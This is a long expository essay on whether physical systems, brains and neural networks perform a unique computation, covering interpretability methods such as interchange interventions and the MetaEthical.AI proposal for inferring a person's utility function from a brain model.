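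The regress seems avoidable if we only want to know which physical differences have effects. How we group a system's states doesn't change whether the printer's arm moves or the student picks up the pill. Connections to the outside world can therefore rule out a threshold that makes no difference to anything else, but not the swap between AND and OR, which leaves every effect the same.

Hemmo and Shenker's solution is to adopt the identity theory for all mental states. The student's desire for relief would then be a particular physical property of her brain, so no choice of labels could change it. The drawback is that a digital copy of her brain would lack that property and so would not have the desire.

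### Content, function and use

On a semantic account, the meanings of a system's states determine what it computes. If 5 volts in the gate means "true", the gate computes AND. The car doors are a problem for this account because the sensors' voltages have a definite meaning, yet we can still describe the gate as an AND for shut doors or an OR for open ones. Similarly, a signal that an option is worth a lot also indicates that choosing it over the alternatives loses little. The main objection, as with Sprevak's view, is that we would need the meanings before we could identify the program.

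Schweizer also denies that the symbols in a computation need to mean anything. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), he gives the example of a small Turing machine that turns 01100 into 01110. Anyone can follow its instructions with pencil and paper and check that the steps are right without asking what the digits stand for.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account identifies a system's computation by function instead of meaning. Ma and Kanai (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that, on this account, a computing mechanism has parts that process signals according to a rule, and the rule can apply to signals in any physical medium. The names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the grouping of voltages isn't, because it depends on which differences the mechanism responds to. If every part connected to Shagrir's gate responds only to voltages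 above 5 volts, then 5 volts is the right threshold. If the parts respond differently to each of the three voltage ranges, the gate computes with three values, and AND and OR are both simplified descriptions of that computation.

This account deals fairly well with thresholds, but it doesn't settle which voltage counts as "true". The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski appeals to the purpose for which the mechanism evolved. Bishop and Nasuto object that natural selection favours mechanisms that keep animals alive, and the same mechanism with the same purpose can still have incompatible computational descriptions. A circuit that reliably picks the most nourishing fruit helps an animal equally whether we say it maximises value or minimises cost.

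Another possibility is that nothing computes without a user. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) defines computing as using a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. For example, you could add 2 and 3 by pouring two cups of water into a jug, adding three more, and reading the level. You encode the numbers as volumes of water, the volumes combine physically, and you decode the sum from the level. This definition also explains what is wrong with saying that everything computes. A stone on the floor undergoes physical changes, but if nobody uses them to find anything out, calling them a computation adds nothing.

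Computing with the jug relates physics to mathematics in the same way an experiment does. A physicist represents a system mathematically, calculates what it should do, and checks whether the result is close enough to what happens. The person with the jug already trusts that volumes of water add up, so she can use the water to calculate. Her encoding determines which computation the jug performs. If she treated each cup as a tenfold increase, the same water would multiply 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000.

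It is harder to say who uses the student's brain. Horsman and colleagues require a "computational entity" to do the encoding and decoding, but it need not be human or conscious, or intend anything. Perhaps one part of her brain uses another, but then we would have to find out how the first part decodes the signals it receives, which is much the same problem. Ma and Kanai add that a user's choice of encoding leaves the device's behaviour unchanged, so we learn more from it about the user's purposes than about the device.

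Schweizer accepts that computation depends on purposes and sees no problem with this. He thinks there is no deep fact about whether something "really" runs a program. Engineers describe traffic lights and parking-ticket machines as finite-state automata because it helps them, just as we might describe an old clock as a timekeeper, a thermometer or a doorstop. Thinking of a desktop computer as running software helps us predict it far better, but thinking of a stone that way helps very little.

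He argues that stricter accounts exclude genuine computations. For example, when a person works through a Turing machine's steps on paper, one sketch doesn't cause the next, so the causal structure doesn't match the program. Chalmers could reply that the person is part of the system, and that she would have drawn something different if an earlier sketch had been different.

Schweizer's account suits engineering, but it makes the student's utility function depend on who is describing her. An employer, a doctor and a drug company might each find a different description useful. The proposal was meant to let an AI learn what she wants, so the answer can't depend on the purposes of the people who build the AI.

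### Averaging over the interpretations

Brian Tomasik suggests that we needn't choose a single computation. His essay on Reducing Suffering proposes to judge a physical system by all the computations we could find in it and give more weight to the plausible ones:

moral value of p = Σ V(c) × w(i)

Here p is the physical system, i is a way of interpreting it, c is the computation it performs under that interpretation, V(c) is how good or bad the computation is, and the weights w(i) add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system would follow the program reliably, and if the system would also have followed the branches it didn't use. To account for simplicity, Tomasik suggests a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into the computation's states. Each extra bit halves the weight, so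 an interpretation that takes 20 more bits than another gets less than a millionth of the other's weight.

Tomasik gives an example of how this could work for rewards. A program takes the same action three times, receives 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. Then it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and stops. If these are ordinary binary numbers, the first rewards are 3, 6 and 7, and the program stops after larger rewards of 15, 11 and 8. In a common code for negative numbers, however, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8, which makes the program's behaviour much easier to explain.

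The example shows that behaviour can favour one code over another. But the ordinary binary numbers also make sense as costs, since the program would then accept costs of 3, 6 and 7 and reject larger ones. We could test this by giving it a choice between 0011 and 0111. It should take 0111 if the numbers are rewards and 0011 if they are costs. No such test can distinguish two readings if they differ only in that one reverses both the order of the numbers and whether the program picks higher or lower ones.

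Those readings are also a problem for the weights, because the readings are about equally simple and reliable. Suppose one reading of the student's burn is a pain with a value of −9, and the reverse reading is a pleasure with a value of +9 that takes one more bit to specify. The weights are then ⅔ and ⅓, and the burn has an overall value of −9 × ⅔ + 9 × ⅓ = −3. This is only a third of the pain in the first reading, and that fraction depends on which programming language we use to count the bits.

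Another problem, Tomasik points out, is that very simple computations get very high weights because they are easy to find. For example, any physical process implements an automaton that moves from one state to another, if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. We could say that such computations have almost no value, or we could accept that they matter more than people do because there are so many of them.

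He also considers treating the weights as probabilities by asking which computation best explains the physical system. But the best explanation of a physical system is usually its physics. With enough data, this method might select the exact laws that govern the brain's particles, and we would then learn nothing about what the person wants.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Searle and Bishop have long argued that running a program can't by itself make a machine conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, reaches the same conclusion by asking how physical states come to count as symbols. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he does not present the paper as his employer's view. The argument has four steps:

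1. Physical processes are continuous. A voltage that rises from 0 to 5 passes through every value in between.
2. Symbolic computation requires a finite set of meaningful states, such as 0 and 1.
3. Physics doesn't divide the continuous process into those states. An agent that already has experiences must do so, and Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore depends on experience, so it can't be what produces experience.

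In one of Lerchner's examples, described by Ma and Kanai, we could read a changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices. Nothing about the voltage makes one of these readings correct. Lerchner thinks adding cameras and motors to a computer wouldn't settle the matter, because a converter still has to turn the camera's signal into numbers under a scheme that somebody chose. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but because of its physical make-up rather than its program.

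If the argument succeeds, it also threatens the proposal to define a utility function. The program in the student's brain would exist only relative to a mapmaker, so a neuroscientist's way of dividing up her brain activity would partly determine what she wants. If she is instead the mapmaker for her own brain, we would have to know how she divides up the world before we could identify the program, but we were hoping to learn that from the program.

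The step from continuous physics to a mapmaker is the weakest. Many continuous systems have natural divisions. A light switch passes through every position between off and on, but it snaps to one end or the other if you let go. Ma and Kanai point out that neurons either fire or don't. They also note that Lerchner distinguishes such physical divisions from meaningful symbols, and he thinks only the symbols need a mapmaker. This claim is much more plausible, but a defender of computation can accept it and deny that computation needs meaningful symbols.

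### Structure that survives relabelling

Ma and Kanai make this reply in detail. They agree that labels depend on an observer but deny that causal structure does. We can call a voltage "1" or "0" without affecting which transistor it switches on. To find out what the voltage does, we have to change it and see how the rest of the circuit responds. A claim about the effects of that change can be wrong about the circuit in a way that a label can't.

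They therefore look for properties that stay the same however we rename a system's states. In the gate from the first truth table, one voltage appears at the output only if both inputs have it, while the other appears if either input has it. This holds whichever voltage we call "true", so "AND" and "OR" are two names for the same behavior. The Beethoven example is a weaker objection to such a property because, like Putnam's mapping, it covers only a single run.

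Ma and Kanai also require that the parts of any computation that could matter to consciousness affect each other in an organised way. They contrast a small network that settles into stored patterns with a table that lists the network's outputs. If we disturb one unit of the network slightly, the others push it back towards the stored pattern. Disturbing an entry in the table has no comparable effect, even though the table gave the same outputs as the network before the disturbance.

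Before testing a brain, scientists still have to decide where the system ends, which variables to measure and what interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai concede that physics doesn't make these decisions, but they argue that experiments can show that a decision was bad, for instance if the chosen variables don't affect each other as predicted. Researchers must also choose how finely to describe the system. There are mathematical criteria for this, such as choosing the level at which interventions reveal most about what happens next, but different criteria can select different levels. So the reply establishes that there are facts about a brain's causal structure once we have made certain choices, and that those choices aren't arbitrary, but not that only one set of choices is right.

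This reply only partly helps us find out what the student wants. In the invented circuit, the causal structure determines that she does whatever has the higher voltage. But "greatest value", "least cost" and "greatest cost" are all labels for that fact. We can infer a preference from the structure if we assume that an agent wants whatever it steers towards. That assumption is reasonable for a hungry animal but poor for an addict who craves a drug without enjoying it.

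Bishop and Nasuto doubt that causal structure is enough to settle which computation a system performs. They accept that a good computational description has to match the mechanism, but they say this doesn't make computation part of the mechanism. They argue that two different machines can perform the same computation, so the computation must be something abstract they share, and somebody has to decide which machines share it.

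That last step seems too quick. Two objects that both weigh five kilograms also share something abstract, but their weight doesn't depend on anyone's decision. Tomasik makes a similar comparison with tables. We could mentally carve a table shape out of any large block of stone, but nobody concludes that there's no difference between a table and a block. The comparison supports a difference of degree, since some objects are borderline tables.

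Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program whose outputs control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. The program's internal steps are the same as when it plays against a person, but it no longer seems right to say that it is trying to win. Someone who thinks a system's computation determines its goal could reply that the computation is the same and only its use has changed, but then the computation alone doesn't determine the goal.

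Their own view is that meaning comes from metabolism. A living body has to keep repairing itself and can fail to, so things can be good or bad for it in a way that they can't be for a computer. As evidence, they cite a robot controlled by cultured rat neurons, which showed no sign of agency or understanding. This is weak evidence, because the culture also lacked nearly everything else a rat's brain has. But the view gives a reason to reject the reversed reading of the student's circuit, since burns damage her body and avoiding them is good for it. It explains much less about why she would rather pass the exam than have her hand stop hurting, since neither does much to keep her alive.

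### Doing without a simple rule

We may never find a short rule that takes a description of physics and returns the computations it contains. Some people who hope to define moral value in terms of computation say they could accept this. Human values are complex, and few philosophers expect to capture them in one formula. Judgments about whether a system runs a program might be similarly complex, and we could improve our approximations without ever completing them.

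Critics reply that ethics would then rest on something unstable. If two equally good interpretations of the same system disagree about whether it contains suffering, we could argue for either conclusion. They would rather define pleasure and pain directly in physical terms, so that the definition doesn't depend on interpretation. They also warn against concluding too soon that there is no deeper theory. Early in the nineteenth century, electricity and magnetism looked like a collection of separate rules of thumb, even though a deeper theory existed.

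Some answers can be better than others even if the choice between them isn't fully objective. The usual mathematical measure of simplicity depends on a choice of programming language, and with a strange enough language, the simplest continuation of a long row of zeros is a one. Scientists use simplicity anyway because such languages look contrived, even though it is hard to say exactly why without relying on another language. An interpretation under which a bag of popcorn contains a cat's mind looks contrived in the same way.

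This is a sensible attitude for someone deciding how to treat animals or machines. It is more awkward for the proposal, which was attractive because an exact definition of a person's utility function would spare designers from describing human values themselves. If the definition relies on human judgments about which computations a brain performs, designers have to describe those judgments or get an AI to learn them.

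## Causal tests of what a network computes

Researchers can inspect and change every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a living brain. Such a network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines values from the layer before. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how these networks produce their outputs. Because nothing in the network is hidden, researchers can check whether the question "which computation does this system perform?" has a single answer, and they have usually found several.

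### Swapping values between runs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. To intervene on a model, we override one of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at a value we choose. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a system if we can translate the system's states and interventions into the algorithm's so that, for every intervention with a translation,

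translation of (system's result after the intervention) = algorithm's result after the translated intervention

This is close to the way Chalmers used combinatorial-state automata, but it makes us state which translations we allow.

The usual test of whether a system implements an algorithm is an interchange intervention. We run the system on one input, the source, and record an internal value. Then we run it on another input, the base, but replace the value at the same place with the recorded one. If the system implements the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

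Suppose a tiny network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hidden unit holds x + y, the other holds z, and the network outputs the sum of the two units. We want to test the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first, then adds z.

| Run | Input | First unit (x + y) | Second unit (z) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Source | 5, 3, 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Base with the source's first unit | 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

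The algorithm predicts (5 + 3) + 4 = 12, so the network passes. Another algorithm adds the last two numbers first. Swapping its intermediate sum gives 1 + (3 + 6) = 10, but swapping the network's first unit gives 12 and swapping its second gives 9. The two algorithms give the same answer for every ordinary sum, so only the intervention distinguishes them.

Real networks rarely keep one quantity in one unit. Suppose the first unit held 2(x + y) + 3z, the second held (x + y) + 2z, and the output was the first minus the second. This network also adds correctly, but swapping the first unit gives 23 and swapping the second gives −2. To find x + y, we double the first unit and subtract three times the second. If we use that formula to swap x + y while keeping z, the output is 12 again. An alignment map is a reversible formula that re-describes a layer's units as new variables.

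Researchers can train a program to find such maps, a method called distributed alignment search. They score a map by how often the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, answering yes if both pairs match or both differ. A simple rotation of the layer's variables matched the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results, but no grouping of the network's individual units did.

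### What happens when any map is allowed

How complicated may a map be? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, interchange interventions rule out almost nothing. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
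2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always put it in different states.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If a layer's state identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and calculate every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can calculate what the algorithm would output and put the layer into a state that makes the network output the same thing. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, just as Putnam's mapping supplied the computation attributed to the rock. Unlike Putnam's mapping, which covered only a single run, this one works for every input and every swap.

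The theorem does not apply to the two-unit adder because the adder loses information. The inputs 1, 2, 4 and 2, 1, 4 leave its hidden units in exactly the same state, but after the swap the rival algorithm predicts 10 for one and 11 for the other, so no map can be correct for both.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn such maps. They used the task with two pairs and a second task for language models. In the second task, a model is given text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm for this task records the order of the names and uses it to pick the right one. The language models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

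| Network | Can it do the task? | Swaps predicted correctly with flexible, non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained on pairs | Yes | Nearly all, in every layer |
| Small network, untrained | No | Over 80% |
| Language models of all sizes, untrained | No | 100% |
| Two smallest language models, fully trained | No | Fewer than when untrained |
| Largest language model, fully trained | Yes | Nearly all |

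An untrained network's parameters are random, so it has not learned any algorithm for the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If a network that can't do the task can get a perfect score on a test, passing that test is poor evidence that a network works in the proposed way.

Some attempts failed. An odd algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map-learning program was too small for it. They also found that maps for the mango task failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

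Restricting the maps to linear ones, which can only add and subtract multiples of the units' values, gives more believable results. With linear maps, the largest language model approached a perfect score only once it had learned the task. But some networks store information non-linearly, and linear maps can miss it. Researchers therefore have to choose between linear maps, which may miss the real algorithm, and unrestricted maps, which let nearly any algorithm pass. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps here but say they can't formally justify that choice. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the ordinary task, so the maps may have supplied some of the ability to do it.

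### What else a mapping should do

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and describe it as a stronger version of the triviality arguments about rocks. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which some map fits. Such a map would in principle let us control the network through the algorithm's variables, and they think a minimal definition of implementation shouldn't require more.

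Geiger and colleagues argue, however, that some true claims of this kind explain nothing. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know how it will behave with new inputs and after further learning, so they also require a mapping to help us predict behaviour we haven't observed. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those answers agree. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should manage the same task when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that covers only faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues think a mapping is more likely to generalise if it uses the system's own way of storing information, and they cite work in which linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

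They also argue that the complicated maps are hard to find, because Sutter and colleagues' program couldn't learn them. But the program seems to have failed only on the algorithm that scored 50%, since it learned the other maps well. The failure with new names is better evidence for their view.

Requiring planner–reward pairs for the student's brain to predict her behavior would exclude some of the strange ones. The pair that rewards her for "whatever she does" can't predict what she will do on a new kind of morning unless we already know her whole policy. But the requirement doesn't help us choose between the pair in which she misreads labels and wants relief and the sign-reversed pair, because both can predict what she will do.

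### How many explanations fit one network

In this field, a circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuit explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one meets the field's standards. They trained networks small enough to check exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR. A network can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

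Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two candidates and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every interchange intervention. Each algorithm passed in at least one place. These counts leave out interpretations that differ only in which value is called 0 and which 1, so the swap between AND and OR can't account for them.

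The median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer units to spare. This is mildly encouraging, since a brain does many things with the same neurons, but no network in the study had exactly one circuit interpretation.

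Simplicity didn't single out an explanation either, and a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why. A network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces this behaviour, as does a circuit containing only B, and the two circuits are the same size. In this case, intervening on single units shows which circuit is correct. If X is 1 and we set A to 0, the circuit containing only A predicts an output of 0, but the real network still outputs 1 because of B. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units.

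*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in larger language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. If brains are similar, alternative explanations are more likely for the student's choice about the pill than for her choice to pull her hand off the stove.

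Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation of a network may not need to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and engineers can use either. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to control a network can use any explanation that works. An AI that is supposed to act on what the student wants can't, because two explanations could predict her choices equally well but lead it to help her in different ways.

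### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Limiting maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose we add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unit with the part of the model that controls the verb. If we then swap in the value for "woman" while the model reads about a man, it writes "are". The model therefore passes a test for the rule that women take plural verbs, even though it has never used that rule.

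The same trick works on the adder. If we add a third hidden unit that holds y and has no effect on the output, we can make the network appear to add the last two numbers first. The source's y + z is 9, and the base's y, read from the third unit, is 2, so the map sets the unit for z to 7. The output is 3 + 7 = 10, as the rival algorithm predicts, and the method works for every pair of inputs. But changing only the third unit doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't use that unit when it adds.

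Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in real models, on a grammar task and on two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that an algorithm must pass the interventions to be a faithful description, but that passing isn't enough. In the student's case, a map could join neurons that register the day of the week to neurons that move her hand. Swapping "Saturday" into an exam morning would then make her take the pill, even if her brain never uses the day when it chooses.

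*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even a perfect match doesn't by itself establish where in the system each of the algorithm's variables is located. Researchers also rely on assumptions that they often don't state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three behind experiments that copy values between runs: that the chosen parts include every relevant causal path, that the swap doesn't activate a normally inactive path, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest.

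Better tests seem possible. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct explanations are uncontroversial, to see which could distinguish those explanations from deliberately wrong ones. Measures were reliable only if they were based on interventions and also disturbed the parts that the explanation left out, to check that those parts didn't matter. The researchers' own measure passed in all ten systems, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions. However, they built the mapping from system to explanation by hand in each case, and somebody studying a brain would have to find the mapping first.

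### A microprocessor under a neuroscientist's methods

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulated microprocessor as neuroscientists analyse brains. The chip was the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

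An electrical engineering student can explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses circuits such as adders to change the numbers stored in its registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

| Method | What it seemed to show | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type, used in different circuits |
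| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They perform general operations, such as parts of an addition |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
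| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | In one game, it missed a real influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | How the chip uses these signals to process instructions |

A transistor's activity can rise and fall with brightness because both depend on the stage of the game. A neuron's activity might likewise track the value of a juice without being part of the calculation that selects the juice. The disabled transistors give reason for similar caution in interpreting brain damage. If a monkey chooses badly without some region, it needed that region for the task, but we can't conclude that the region computes value.

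The study leaves open whether someone could work out how the chip works from its activity. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and counted a game as broken if it failed to draw its first frame. They mostly explored the data without a specific algorithm in mind. They point out that they could have searched for an adder if they had known to look for one, and that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. Brains also differ from chips, but most of the differences they list, such as the brain's randomness and its many types of cell, should make brains harder to understand.

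### What could be tested in a living brain

Researchers already use most of the methods in the table on animals, and some on people, but the interventions are much cruder than those on a chip. In 2017, Jonas and Kording wrote that removing individual neurons was just becoming possible, and only in simple nervous systems. Other parts of a brain can also take over from a damaged part. It is also very hard to design a task that uses just one kind of computation.

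A proper interchange intervention would be harder still, because an experimenter would have to record the activity of a chosen group of neurons in one situation and recreate it in another, leaving everything else as it was. A researcher can return a network to exactly the same starting state thousands of times, but an animal remembers the previous trial, and its neurons vary from one trial to the next. Researchers have changed monkeys' choices by stimulating their orbitofrontal cortex, but this only roughly approximates an interchange intervention, because they didn't copy a particular value from one choice to another. Researchers could run every test in this field on an accurate simulation of a brain, but they would then face the same questions about maps and rival explanations.

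Suppose we could run this test on the student. On one exam morning she reads the label correctly and takes the pill, and on another she misreads it and doesn't. We copy one pattern of activity from the first morning into the second, and she reaches for the pill. If the result holds up with other pills and mornings, we have good evidence that this pattern affects her choice. We still have to decide whether the pattern is her belief about drowsiness or a dislike of taking pills before exams. Checking whether it changes when a pharmacist explains the label would help, since beliefs usually respond to evidence. But people's wants often change when they learn new facts too, so we would be relying on an assumption about how beliefs and wants differ, which the swap can't test.

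## The MetaEthical.AI proposal for fitting a decision algorithm to a brain

MetaEthical.AI, a project by the philosopher and programmer June Ku, gives an explicit rule for deciding which patterns in a brain are beliefs and which are desires. It is the most direct attempt so far to compute a utility function from a brain. Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, describes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally capable AI that no real computer could run. Ku wanted an equally exact definition of an AI that does what it should, and wrote it as a program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory.

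Ku assumes that the program has unlimited computing power and a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world, including the brains of its adults. Ku imagines an oracle supplying this model, but thinks whole brain emulations would probably be enough. These assumptions set aside the engineering problems so that we can ask how to calculate what the student wants from a full account of her brain.

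### Choosing the decision algorithm

A decision algorithm describes a brain in terms of credences, which are degrees of belief, and preferences. Many such descriptions are possible for one brain. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) selects the one that does best on these criteria:

1. Structure. A function f translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.
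2. Compression. The algorithm gives a short description of how the brain moves from state to state.
3. Coherence. The credences obey the laws of probability and fit the agent's own causal models.
4. Instrumental rationality. The agent chooses what serves its preferences, given its beliefs.
5. Ambition. The algorithm explains as much of the brain as possible.

The structural requirement comes from Chalmers, who requires a match to hold for every input, not only for what happened on one run. The demand for a rational agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what it would be rational for it to do. Many algorithms meet Chalmers's condition, and Ku uses Dennett's idea to choose between them. Philosophers use the term "charity" for this preference for interpretations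 that make an agent sensible.

A toy brain with four cells shows what each criterion contributes. Cell P registers how much a burnt hand hurts, and cell M registers how much today's exam matters, both from 0 to 9. Cell W is 1 if the label on the pills seems to warn of drowsiness and 0 otherwise. The last cell makes the hand take a pill whenever P is greater than W × M. The first three cells have 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of values, and the brain takes the pill in 135 of them.

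One candidate algorithm treats W as its degree of belief that the pill causes drowsiness. It values relief at P and drowsiness at −M, so taking the pill is worth P − W × M and leaving it is worth 0. It picks the better option, and leaves the pill if the two are equal. The rival candidate has the same belief but the opposite values, and it picks the option that is worse by its own values.

| | Wants relief, picks the better option | Wants pain, picks the worse option |
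|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the brain's | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Length (a plain list of the choices takes 200 bits) | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Coherent credences | Yes | Yes |
| Choices that are at least as good as the alternative, by its own values | 200 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Cells it explains | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The figure of 60 bits is invented, but the two lengths should be nearly equal because the candidates differ only in their signs. The 20 choices are ties, and only instrumental rationality separates the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can tell wants from mistakes without an assumption beyond the behaviour, and Ku's assumption is charity.

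An algorithm whose only desire is to do whatever the last cell makes it do would also be acceptable under charity alone. It is perfectly rational and nearly as short, but it scores worse on ambition because it gives the other three cells no role as beliefs or desires.

Compression helps only if we count the length of the translation f as well as the length of the algorithm. Otherwise a complicated enough f could fit almost any algorithm to the brain, just as unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm to a neural network.

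Charity can also lead us to describe a mistake as something the brain wants. Suppose that severe pain makes the toy brain forget about the exam, so that it always takes the pill when P is 6 or more. This changes 10 of its 200 choices. We could keep the old values and call the change a lapse. The brain then picks an option it ranks lower in 6 of those 10 cases and is indifferent in the other 4. Or we could say that relief from severe pain is worth 10, more than any exam. On that description the brain never makes a mistake, so charity favours it if the two descriptions are equally long. Ku's proposal has to correct this kind of mistake later, when it uses the person's own standards to revise her values.

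### Giving the symbols a meaning

We supplied labels like "relief" and "exam" in the toy example, but a brain has no labels. Ku's definition begins with sense data, the brain's most basic sensory states, each of which refers only to its own occurrence. More complex thoughts combine these through logic and causation. The student's concept of the stove might be roughly "whatever causes this warmth, this orange glow and, when I reach out, this pain".

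Starting from sense data helps to exclude another odd interpretation. Suppose we keep the first candidate's numbers but replace "relief" with "a worse pain". The brain now wants its hand to hurt more and believes that the pill will make this happen, so taking the pill is rational and charity doesn't exclude this interpretation. But if the pain cell refers to its own activity, that activity falls each time the pill works, and an agent that learns from experience should give up the belief. The toy brain never learns, so nothing rules out the interpretation in its case. The student does learn and has taken painkillers before, so her experience counts against it.

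A commenter on a 2021 talk by Ku doubted that anything inside the head could determine what a desire is about. The commenter gave the example of a thermostat in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. We can't tell whether the thermostat's goal is to warm or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter thought people were similar, because a superintelligence could find much the same brains in two different settings and draw different conclusions about what humans value. If it first met a human with an electrode stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in the environment they evolved in, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies.

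Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs or desires refer only to their own sensory states, and that being wired to different things is not enough to make a system refer to them. A system comes to refer to outside things by reasoning in a way that makes "the cause of this and that sensory state" a better explanation of its behaviour than "this sensory state".

Ku thought the commenter was relying on a causal theory of reference, on which a term refers to whatever has the right causal connection to it. Ku instead holds a form of descriptivism, on which a term refers to whatever fits a description in the thinker's head. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals, yet they differ in meaning. Descriptivists explain the difference by saying that each phrase has an intension, a rule that gives its reference in every possible world. This rule can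 be in the brain even when the things the phrase refers to are outside it.

This seems right about the student, whose brain contains a detailed model of what pills and exams do. It works less well for the thermostat. Even if the thermostat's states refer only to the bending of its spring, we still need to know whether its goal is for the spring to bend or to straighten. It has no beliefs about what its switch does, so either answer is equally consistent with its internal workings. Ku could reasonably say that a thermostat is too simple to have a goal, but the parts of a human brain that resemble thermostats, such as the circuits that regulate salt and thirst, are harder cases.

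A description may also fit the wrong thing. People's ideas about the world are often mistaken, so whatever best matches the student's idea of a good education may not be what she meant.

### A better explanation for whom

The commenter's deeper worry was about who would find an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires "better". Laplace's demon, which knows the state of every particle and can calculate what each will do, could predict the molecules in a person's brain. It could also predict which button she will press more reliably than any psychologist, without needing the idea that she wants anything. The commenter would want to tell the demon, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning standards for what counts as having beliefs and desires.

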